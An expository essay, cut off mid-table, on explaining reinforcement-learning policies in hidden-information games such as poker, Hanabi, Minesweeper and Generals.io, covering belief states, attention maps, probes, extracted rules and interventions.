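# Explaining what a reinforcement-learning policy has learned in a hidden-information game: attention maps, probes and extracted rules

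## What is there to explain in a policy that plays with hidden information?

A reinforcement-learning policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes what a player has observed and returns an action or a probability for each available action. A program learns this function by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In a card or board game, the reward is usually the result of the game. Nobody tells the program how to play, and training produces a very large set of numerical weights from which a person cannot read a strategy.

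Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make learned policies understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play, or one action in one situation. Hidden information makes all three harder to explain. A poker player acts partly on what it has inferred about cards it can't see, so an explanation of its policy has to cover those inferences as well as its actions.

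### Acting on what one cannot see

In a hidden-information game, at least one player cannot see everything that matters. The amount hidden varies greatly. An opponent in Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while an opponent in Stratego, a board wargame in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stratego system called Ataraxos, trained by self-play, in which the network played against itself and shifted probability towards the decisions that led to wins. Ataraxos then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. It had learned from no human games, so there is no human teacher to ask for reasons.

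Kuhn poker is a three-card game small enough to illustrate the remaining terms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) solves it completely. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king; the third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets a chip, the second may bet after a check, and whoever faces a bet folds or calls. An observation is what a player sees at one moment, and the history is everything the player has seen and done so far. An information set is the set of all game situations that a player cannot tell apart given that history. For example, a player who holds the queen and faces a bet may be up against the jack or the king, and the policy must use the same action probabilities in both cases. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player.

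A network that receives only the current observation cannot distinguish some histories that a player with memory could, so Garrido-Merchán treats the choice between a network with memory and one without as a choice of game. An explanation that says a memoryless network remembers the earlier betting can be rejected without a test.

A belief state gives a probability for each possible hidden situation, given what the player has observed. To update it, one multiplies the old probability of each situation by the chance that the opponent would have acted this way in it, then rescales so that everything adds up to one. Take the player with the queen again. Before any betting, the jack and the king are equally likely. Suppose the opponent bets with every king and with one jack in three. After a bet, the probability of the king is

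(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

If the opponent never bluffed, the same bet would make it certain that they held the king. The belief therefore depends on the opponent's policy as well as on the cards.

There is some reason to expect a good network to carry something like a belief state internally, because in one-player problems the belief state can replace the history without loss. In Garrido-Merchán's example, an object is in one of two rooms and a sensor is right 85% of the time. After two readings of "left", the probability that the object is in the left room is about 0.97, and nothing else in the record matters for the next decision. This doesn't show that any particular network carries such a state. Ataraxos has a dedicated belief network, which its makers trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, and anyone with access can print out its estimates. But they trained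 it afterwards, on games that the finished policy network had played, so its estimates may differ from the ones the policy network relies on.

The opponent who bets with a jack one time in three is playing a mixed strategy, which means deliberately choosing between actions at random with set probabilities. If that player never bluffed, a bet would reveal the king. Sokota and colleagues point out that strong play in Stratego also needs a good deal of randomness. When a policy plays this way, there may be no answer to why it bluffed on a particular occasion beyond the probability, and an explanation has to cover why that probability is one in three.

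### Deductions, guesses and conventions

A policy that plays well may have picked up knowledge of three kinds, which differ in what makes them reliable.

A deduction follows from the rules of the game and what the player has observed, so it holds however the other players behave. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen can deduce that the opponent doesn't. Richer examples come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and they use limited tokens to give hints such as "your first and third cards are red". The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5, and loses a life when someone plays a card that fits no stack.

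Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate exactly how much a player can infer from the rules alone. In their worked example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. Excluding the copies already in view leaves eight equally likely cards, of which three are playable, so the play fails with probability 5/8. When this probability is 0 or 1, the player can deduce whether the play will succeed. Otherwise, the player has only the odds, but calculating them requires no assumptions about the partner, only that the shuffle was fair.

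A statistical guess relies on how opponents tend to behave, so it can be wrong in any one case and become less accurate when the opponents change. Researchers have studied such guesses in Skat, a German trick-taking game. *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games* (2019) describes a predictor that estimates where individual cards lie from the history of moves. Adding it to a simple search program made the program considerably stronger. *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (2019) compares several approaches. The bridge program GIB considered only deals consistent with the play so far. The Skat program Kermit also weighted deals by the opponents' bids. The paper's own method estimates the probability of each exact deal from the moves, so it can capture a pattern such as "the clubs jack or the spades jack, but not both".

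A convention is a regularity between partners that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, and it works only because both follow it. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) uses the example "hinting red means play the second card", the kind of code Hanabi agents develop in ordinary self-play. Nothing in the rules gives the hint that meaning, and a second training run would produce a different convention. The network need not contain anything labelled as a convention, and Bard and colleagues call the word a convenient abstraction when applied to learned policies.

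Researchers can use the exact odds to look for this third kind of knowledge in play. Fukushima and colleagues subtract the actual failure rate of plays from the rate that literal information predicts. Pairs of human players failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. The difference rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points across five levels of reinforcement-learning agents, the first of which learned to read past actions only for their literal content. The higher levels made plays that looked riskier on literal information and still failed less often. A positive difference only suggests this kind of knowledge, since a partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also produces one.

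Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, stopped the agents from making plays in the situations with large gaps. Blocking the plays in one such situation lowered the score little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because the blocked plays partly reappeared in other situations. Blocking several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one alone added up to 0.77. The highest-level agents outscored the average human game, 24.16 to 18.52, but had a smaller gap than the humans, so we can't tell from strength of play which kind of knowledge produced it.

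### Three cells of Minesweeper

Minesweeper strips the problem down. A single player opens cells on a grid, and each safe cell, once open, shows how many of its neighbours are mines. Chance hides the mines, so there are no opponents to read and no partners to agree with. Suppose a revealed 1 touches two hidden cells, a and b, and a revealed 2 touches a, b and one more hidden cell, c. Writing 1 for a mine and 0 for a safe cell:

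a + b = 1
a + b + c = 2

Subtracting the first line from the second gives c = 1, so c is a mine. Players call this the "1–2" pattern, and Minesweeper Online's *Patterns* gives the same derivation. The clues allow only two of the eight ways to fill the three cells: mines at a and c, or at b and c. If nothing else on the board constrains these cells, the belief state gives a and b each a one-half probability of being a mine, and c a probability of one.

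Now let a trained policy flag c as a mine. Four sorts of explanation would each give a different account of that flag.

An attention map shows how heavily one part of a network weights other parts of its input. Here it might show that the part handling c puts large weights on the 1 and the 2, and a person who knows the subtraction will see it in the map. But a policy that had only learned to recognize this corner by its appearance could weight the same two numbers heavily, and the map does not show what the network computes from them. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes such maps for an agent that must remember a coloured beacon, and notes that their value as explanation is still under study.

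Other ways of scoring the input have the same limit. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) explained a policy that had learned Minesweeper on a 4×4 grid with two mines. Their method credits each square with its average effect on the probability of the chosen move, over all combinations of the other squares. The one clue that fixed the position of the second mine received the most credit, as a person would hope. But they warn that such scores do not reveal the agent's internal reasoning.

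A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from a frozen network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and move. A probe might predict "c is a mine" almost perfectly over thousands of boards and still be misleading. The activations may hold both clues in raw form, with the probe doing the subtraction itself, or the network may represent the fact but choose its move in some other way. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) found a similar gap between representing a fact and using it in small language models they had trained by reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information. Probes separated impossible boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, yet the models still answered the impossible boards with ordinary moves.

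An action rule states which move the policy makes under given conditions: "if a hidden cell touches the 2 but not the 1 beside it, flag it." Researchers fit such rules to a policy's recorded decisions; Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, for instance, turns them into an ordered list that runs as a computer program. This one reproduces the flag on c. But give the 2 a fourth hidden neighbour, d. The clues now require only that one of c and d is a mine, and the rule flags both, one of them wrongly. If the policy makes no such mistake, the rule misdescribes it, and no number of boards like the original would expose the error. (How to measure the match between rule and policy, its fidelity, is a subject of its own.)

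A deductive rule draws a certain conclusion about what is hidden. In Minesweeper, for example, if a 2 touches every hidden neighbour of a 1 and exactly one other hidden cell, that other cell is a mine. A person can confirm that the logic is sound, but the rule can easily mislead as an explanation of the policy, because it would be true even if the policy had never played a game.

### From inference to action

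An explanation of the flag therefore has to cover what the policy has inferred about a, b and c, what it does on this board and related ones, and whether the inference causes the action. A record of moves shows only what the policy does, and only on boards that someone has tried. A probe can provide evidence about what the network has inferred.

Answering the causal question requires an intervention, which means changing an input or an activation to see whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Changing the 2 to a 1 makes c safe, so a policy that works from the clues should stop flagging it. One can also leave the board unchanged and alter the activations from which the probe read "c is a mine". If the policy still flags c, the inference was not needed for the flag, although a second route may have taken over, as with the blocked plays in Hanabi.

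Even a correct move needs explaining. A policy that correctly flags c could have used subtraction, a memorised pattern, or a learned estimate that cells in such positions are usually mines, or it could have been lucky. The same is true of human experts. Minesweeper Online recommends memorising patterns because it reduces the time spent thinking.

Changing how a board is presented shows that a model can pick good moves without understanding why they are good. The accuracy of Nagar and Tan's best model fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn in typed characters instead of described in words. When a board was rotated or mirrored, the models picked the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Some of those mismatches may be harmless, since a board can have several best moves, but presentation should make little difference to a player who has worked out why a move is best.

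Players who answer correctly can also differ in which correct answers they tend to choose. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people and three language models Minesweeper puzzles with several right answers, each a cell that the clues forced to be either a mine or safe. On a scale where 1 means an even spread over the right answers and 0 means always the same one, people scored 0.93 and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 0.21. These scores, which cover only correct answers, suggest that people and the model choose differently, but they don't show the reasoning behind either's choices.

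The board with the extra cell d is therefore more useful than many easy boards, because deduction and the shortcut lead to different moves there. A policy that leaves both c and d unflagged has not been using that particular shortcut. It might still be using a larger memorised pattern that includes d, and a network that has played millions of games could have stored many such patterns.

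## What does an attention map show about what the policy has inferred?

An attention map is the easiest of these explanations to obtain. A network with attention already computes the weights each time it chooses a move, so one only has to save and draw them over the board. Whether the map reveals anything about the policy's inferences depends on how the network uses the weights.

### How attention works

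*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network design built around attention, to translate text. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as the words of a sentence or the squares of a board, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Attention is the step that passes information between tokens.

For each token, the network uses matrices learned in training to compute three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more the first token draws on the content in the second token's value.

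To update one token, the network takes the dot product of its query with every key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Finally, the network multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, this is

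Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

In this simplified example with invented numbers, the network is updating the token for the hidden cell c in the Minesweeper "1–2" pattern. It draws on only three tokens, those for the revealed 1, the revealed 2 and a distant cell. The query for c is (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys have four entries, so the network divides each dot product of the query and a key by √4 = 2.

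| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × length of value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 0) | 0.49 |
| The 2 | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 0.5) | 0.33 |
| Distant cell | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 6) | 0.54 |

The weights are e¹, e² and e⁰ (2.72, 7.39 and 1), each divided by their sum, 11.11. The weighted value vectors add up to (0.49, 0.87), which the network uses to update the token for c.

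Each such calculation, with its own matrices, is called a head. Each layer of a transformer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs and adds the result to each token's existing vector. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer starts from the updated tokens. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per attention step. They suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and observed that different heads clearly performed different tasks, many of them related to sentence structure.

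### What the picture leaves out

An attention map for c would colour the 2 brightly, the 1 dimly and the distant cell hardly at all. But the contributions in the last column of the table have the opposite order. The distant cell contributes most because its value vector is long, and the map leaves out value vectors.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both the attention weights in BERT, a language model, and the lengths of the vectors they multiply. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on the marker that separates two passages of text, although changing those weights made no difference to its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. Softmax forces a head's weights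 to add up to one, even when the head has nothing to collect, and the finding supports the idea that the marker receives the weight in those cases. In a game, a brightly coloured corner of the board on an attention map could likewise be where a head puts weight when it has nothing to collect.

A reader of an attention map can also underestimate an input with a small weight, because the input's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as on the weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

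A second problem is that attention weights become harder to interpret in deeper layers, because after the first layer the token for a square also carries information from other squares. A large weight on that token in layer five may therefore reflect information about another part of the board. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this effect in a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because "key" is. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

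Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout as a partial remedy. It treats each token's representation as half its previous representation and half the information added by attention, then multiplies the weights through all the layers back to the original input. In the last layer, this raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. On a model that classified the sentiment of sentences, however, neither raw weights nor rollout correlated above 0.13 with a different measure of importance. Rollout also uses only the weights, so it has the same problem with value vectors, and in these experiments it averaged over all the heads in a layer.

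The map also covers only the layer it comes from. Later layers may use the information a head collects, combine it with other information, or leave it unused.

### Attention maps in earlier agents

One way to avoid some of these problems is to build the network so that all information has to pass through the attention step. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, did this for 57 Atari games. Their agent first turned the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. The part of the network that chose actions could access this grid only by issuing four queries and receiving four weighted sums in return, one from each head. Even with this restriction, the agents' median score was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a standard network without it.

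The maps showed some recognizable strategies. In Ms Pacman, the weights ran along the paths ahead of the player, and the agent took another path when there was a ghost. In Breakout, an attention head kept its weight on a spot some way from the paddle, and the agent moved once the ball crossed that spot. Mott and colleagues called such spots tripwires. They are interesting for hidden-information games because the weight falls on a place where nothing is visible yet.

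Mott and colleagues also tested whether the maps were accurate. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and found no drop in performance in four games, so the agent was mostly using the bright areas. They also pasted a fish into the image in Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where none had ever appeared. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot didn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This intervention is better evidence than a map alone. Mott and colleagues still cautioned that the maps may not fully explain the agent's behaviour. The network that built the grid had a memory and mixed neighbouring locations, so a bright location could also reflect earlier frames or nearby pixels.

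Atari games show most of what matters on the screen. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* tested tasks that require memory, using tokens that each stood for one past observation instead of one place. In one task, the agent sees only six cells of a small grid world at a time and has to find a coloured beacon, then go to the flag of the same colour. In the attention maps, every observation after the beacon puts a large weight on the moment when the agent saw it. In one run, the agent came across the yellow flag first, kept exploring until it found a red beacon, and then went to the red flag. In another, it needed the blue flag but could see only the green one. It put weight on the blue beacon and on its first observation, which had shown where the two flags were, and then backed towards the blue flag.

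These weights fell on what a person would want to remember. But the maps come from single runs and omit all weights below 0.2, and the experiments did not test whether removing the attention to the beacon made the agent choose the wrong flag. The maps also show memory more than inference, because the beacon displays the answer and the agent only has to retrieve it. In contrast, no observation contains the position of an opponent's hidden base until a player finds it.

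### A head that follows the hidden general

Straka, Lisý and Schmid looked for such an inference in a policy that plays Generals.io better than any human (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Generals.io is an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player starts from a base called the general, builds armies, and wins by capturing the other player's general. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

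Fog covers everything except the cells a player owns and the cells next to them, but the player still has clues to where the enemy general is. The two generals always start at least 17 steps apart, and a public scoreboard shows each player's total land and total army. The place where a player first meets enemy units also suggests which direction the general is in.

Straka and colleagues trained their policy by self-play, rewarding only wins and using no human games. The policy ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

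The network receives a grid of 24 by 24 cells with 38 numbers for each cell. Some of these numbers serve as a memory, such as a mark on every general the player has ever seen. The network cuts the grid into 64 patches of 3 by 3 cells and makes each patch a token. Two more tokens carry the recent history of the opponent's land and army totals. A last token collects information for an estimate of who will win. Straka and colleagues call it the value token, but "win-estimate token" is clearer because the token is unrelated to the value vectors in the attention formula. The network has seven layers of eight attention heads each, for a total of 56.

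In one of these heads, in the sixth layer, the weights from the win-estimate token to the 64 patches seemed to follow the enemy general. Straka and colleagues show four moments from one game. On turn 1, the weights form a broad band around the player's own start, which fits the 17-step rule. By turn 44, after first contact with the enemy, they cover about a third of the map, with three likely regions. By turn 55, they are concentrated around one patch, although the player has not seen the enemy again. On turn 233, the player can see the general, and the weights are on its patch.

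The change between turns 44 and 55 is the most intriguing. Straka and colleagues suggest that an opponent at one of the nearer places could have attacked by then, so the lack of an attack makes those places less likely. This would be an inference about something hidden, like updating a belief after a bet in Kuhn poker. But the player may also have uncovered more cells and found them empty during those eleven turns, and the scoreboard totals have changed. We can't tell from one game which of these shifted the attention weights.

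To check the pattern more widely, Straka and colleagues recorded 2,048 self-play games, totaling 1.5 million turns. For each turn, they compared the location of the patch that had the largest attention weight with the enemy general's true position.

| Phase of the game | Largest weight on the right patch | Within one patch | Average distance in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 3% | 23% | 3.1 |
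| After contact, general unseen | 32% | 79% | 1.1 |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% | 0.1 |
| Uniformly random guess | 1.6% | 12% | – |

Although the 94% figure is the most striking, it is the least informative about inference, because once the player has seen the general, the input marks its position for the rest of the game. The head only has to retrieve that position, as with the coloured beacon.

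The head's 3% accuracy before contact is hardly better than a guess. The random guess in the table covers all 64 patches, but the smallest boards, at 17 by 17 cells, fill only about 36 of them. A guess restricted to such a board would be right almost 3% of the time, and within one patch about 20% of the time. The low accuracy is not a fault in the head, because a player knows little beyond the minimum distance before contact.

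The strongest evidence comes from after contact, while the general is still hidden. The input doesn't contain the general's position, but the largest weight is on the right patch 32% of the time, 20 times as often as a random guess would be. Accuracy also improves as time passes after the first contact. The mixing of tokens is less of a worry here than it usually is in a late layer, because the weights are compared with the general's true position and line up with it whatever the patch tokens contain by then.

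It is harder to say how sophisticated the inference is, because a random guess is such a weak baseline. A simple rule such as "pick an unexplored patch behind the first enemy unit you saw" might also do far better than 1.6%. *InfoChess* (2026), which studies a chess-like game with a hidden king, has two belief models that suggest fairer comparisons. One spreads its probability evenly over the squares still in fog, and the other is a small transformer trained to predict the king's true position from the history of the game. If the head in Generals.io did no better than the even spread, it would have learned little beyond which cells remain hidden. The accuracy of a trained predictor would show roughly how much there was to infer.

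High attention on the right patch also doesn't show that the policy holds a belief state. Softmax makes every head's weights add up to one, so that sum isn't evidence that the weights are probabilities. If they were, the general would be in a patch with a weight of 0.3 about 30% of the time. The table scores only the largest weight, so it can't show whether this is true.

It is also unclear what the policy does with the information. The network chooses its moves from the patch tokens alone, while this head feeds the win-estimate token. Information from the head can affect a move only if the patch tokens pick it up in the one remaining layer. The head may mostly help the network estimate who is winning, which plausibly depends on where the enemy general is. Straka and colleagues say that their results do not establish the head's causal role in the policy.

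### The best of 56 heads

Straka and colleagues had first asked more broadly whether individual heads correspond to anything a person would recognize as important in the game. Initially, they found no clear interpretation for most heads, and many seemed to change function when the game changed, for example when a player first met the enemy or captured a castle. The head that follows the general is the exception. It ranked first of the 56 heads by average weight on the general's patch.

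Picking the best of many attention heads is risky because some will look good by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested many small brain regions without correcting for their number, and it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. If 56 heads have nothing to do with the general, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about three will pass on average. If the heads are independent, at least one will pass in more than nine networks out of ten. Also testing for other features, such as castles or borders, makes a lucky match even more likely.

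Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain the result in Generals.io, because the difference between 32% and 1.6% is too large over more than two thousand games. But picking the top-ranked head still tends to exaggerate how good it is, and the ranking does not show how far ahead it was. If several other heads came close, the information would be spread across the network and this head would not be unusual.

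A held-out test corrects for the exaggeration by choosing the head and the measure on half of the games, then scoring that head once on the other half. The split has to be by game, because neighbouring turns of the same game are nearly identical. This avoids what *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then to test it. With so many games, the held-out score would probably still be close to 32%.

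The table covers only self-play, so the head's estimate may be a statistical guess based on this policy's own habits. Games against other opponents would be a harder test. Anyone could run this test on the replays Straka and colleagues have released of 1,147 rated games from the public ladder, mostly against humans. Repeating the whole search on a network from another training run would show whether such a head appears regularly.

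Neither test rules out the subtler false discoveries that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes, which are large compared with chance but no larger than what the same method finds in a network with random weights. One should therefore repeat the search on an untrained copy of the Generals.io network, again taking the best of its 56 heads. An untrained head might well react to the mark on a revealed general, which is unlike anything else in the input. It would be much more surprising if it found a general that was still hidden.

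Ablating the head would show whether it matters. This means replacing its output with something uninformative, such as its average over many games, and recording how the win estimate and the moves change. Doing the same to each of the other 55 heads would show whether this one matters more than the rest, especially on turns when the general is hidden. A more specific test is to shift the head's attention weights to a different plausible patch. If the policy uses the head to decide where to attack, its armies should start to go there.

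A clear change would be good evidence that the policy relies on the head. If nothing changed, other heads might have supplied the same information, much as the blocked plays in Hanabi reappeared in other situations. One would then have to remove groups of the heads ranked just below it as well before concluding that the policy doesn't use an estimate of where the general is.

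## Do the highlighted inputs actually drive the policy's moves?

One attention head in the Generals.io policy tracks the enemy general, but nobody has shown that the policy's moves depend on it. The same doubt applies to any input that an attention map highlights. Testing this requires changing something and seeing how the policy responds, and researchers disagree about what to change.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

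Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which inputs matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this on networks that read a text word by word, then used one attention step to combine the words into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive.

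The agreement was weak. One comparison measure was the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. On film reviews, the gradient's rank correlation with the attention weights averaged 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention step. Jain and Wallace suspected that the reading network had mixed information from other words into each word's vector, the same problem Abnar and Zuidema measured in the deeper layers of a transformer.

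Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but a very different set that emphasized "was" gave the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found substitute weights like these for many texts in every task. The main exception was hospital records that the network classified as diabetic, where a few words are decisive and shuffling changed the prediction a lot.

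Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from replaced weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so a second one doesn't refute the first.

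Their experiments support this. On one of the news tasks, a network with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. If learned attention barely improves a network's score, changing the weights should have little effect. But on the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, they trained whole networks to match the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked, but the weights usually could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, they used each set in a simple model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. The original weights had therefore captured something about which words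 matter that the new ones lacked.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which a person finds convincing, or a faithful one, which correctly describes how the model reached its output. They conceded that their substitute networks should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation. This concession matters more here than the rest of their reply, because finding out what a game policy has learned requires a faithful explanation. Their test with equal weights is also a useful first check on a game policy. If the policy plays just as well with equal weights in some head, that head's map explains little about how it plays.

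*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the dispute led researchers to move from looking at attention to intervening on it. Recent interventions have given mixed results. *STAR* (2026) altered the internal activations of a robot-control model, and the attention maps looked almost the same afterwards, so a map can fail to show a change elsewhere in the network.

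Attention was more informative in *VAttnPO* (2026), which tested a model that reasons in text about images. *VAttnPO* ranked the words of the model's reasoning by how much of their attention fell on the relevant parts of the image. Blocking later words from drawing on the top-ranked ones reduced the probability of the model's answer more than blocking other words did, by about one standard deviation. Neither model was playing a game, but together the results suggest that one has to test attention separately for each network and each claim.

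### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Researchers who explain game-playing agents have often skipped such tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps, which colour each part of the input by its importance to the output. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

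Atrey and colleagues trained agents on two Atari games and tested three such explanations. They used versions of the games that let them edit the game state, such as a brick's position, and then have the game draw the screen as usual.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the bricks behind. Atrey and colleagues found that the saliency map's highlight around a tunnel depended on where the bricks were. The highlight faded when they shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the whole scene didn't preserve it either. The original highlight seemed to confirm a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. These results count against that general claim more than against the map, because the agent may well have responded to that particular gap in that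 particular place.

Atrey and colleagues next tested an agent on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's figure. They altered the displayed number in four ways. Random numbers and repeated resets to zero made the agent play worse, so it depended on the score. Yet the highlight stayed much the same under all four changes, and its small variations correlated only weakly with how much reward the agent lost (0.04 to 0.27). The map correctly marked the score as important but didn't show how the agent used it.

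In their last example, enemies close to the player seemed to be highlighted more. But when they measured 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away barely changed the highlighting.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. Their results show that a person can read a convincing strategy into a map when the agent has no such strategy. They tested only one type of agent, so the results don't show how often maps mislead.

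Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built checks of this kind into their method. They add up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average it over a fixed set of inputs. They repeat this throughout training so that they can distinguish the effects of learning from a saliency method's biases, such as highlighting edges. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods, and check whether differences in the scores match differences in the agents' behaviour. In simulations of human movement, their method revealed agents that relied too heavily on a redundant sense. However, they say that saliency scores alone cannot establish that a policy uses an input.

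A resemblance to human players can't show that the highlighted inputs drive the policy's moves either. Saulières describes a study in which agents' saliency maps became more like human visual attention as the agents learned. This makes the maps more plausible in Wiegreffe and Pinter's sense, but a policy could attend to the same inputs as people and use them differently.

### What does it mean to remove an input?

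Many saliency methods estimate how the policy would act without some part of its input. But most networks can't represent a missing input, so the method has to substitute another value, and the estimate can depend on which value it uses.

Suppose we want to know how much the 2 in the Minesweeper "1–2" pattern matters to the policy's decision about c. Changing the 2 to a 0 creates a board that never occurs in play, because opening a 0 automatically opens all its neighbours. The policy was never trained on such a board, so its response could be almost anything. Covering the 2 again gives a board that looks normal, but it also adds a cell that the policy could open. The policy's move may change because of that extra option rather than because the clue is missing.

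Inputs unlike any the network was trained on are called off-manifold or out-of-distribution. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) gives an example from image recognition. A method searched for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a network's classification of a photograph as "bird" when the other pixels were given random values. The pixels it selected formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the photograph, so they triggered the "bird" classification without explaining why the network had originally classified the photograph that way.

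Someone can also manipulate the results of a saliency method that uses off-manifold inputs by replacing the network with one that gives the same answers on real inputs but different answers on the altered ones. Wäldchen and colleagues list several studies that hid a model's biases in this way.

One alternative is to leave the input unchanged and block a connection inside the network. *VLA-Trace* (2026) does this in robot-control models by adding a large negative number to chosen attention scores before softmax, which makes the corresponding weights practically zero. The input stays realistic, but the network's internal activations may still be unlike any that occurred in training.

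Editing the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did, avoids impossible inputs. This is harder with hidden information, because if the policy remembers earlier observations, those have to fit the edit too. For example, moving an enemy army in Generals.io also requires changing the earlier sightings of that army. Atrey and colleagues warn that their approach would not work well for repeated changes to agents with memory.

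### Connect Four with hidden colours

Another solution is to train the policy on incomplete inputs from the start, so that inputs with missing information resemble its training data. Wäldchen and colleagues did this for Connect Four, in which two players take turns dropping coloured pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a row wins. Players normally see the whole board, but the researchers hid the colours of some pieces from the policy. They always showed which spaces were occupied, so the policy could still tell which moves were legal.

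They trained three policies by self-play. One always saw every colour, another had up to half of the colours hidden at random, and the third had up to all of them hidden. They then tested all three with every colour visible, against a search program that simulated 500, 1,000 or 2,000 games before each move. They also counted how many of the 41 moves in a perfectly played game each policy would have chosen.

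| Colours hidden in training | Wins against 500 simulations | Against 1,000 | Against 2,000 | Perfect moves out of 41 |
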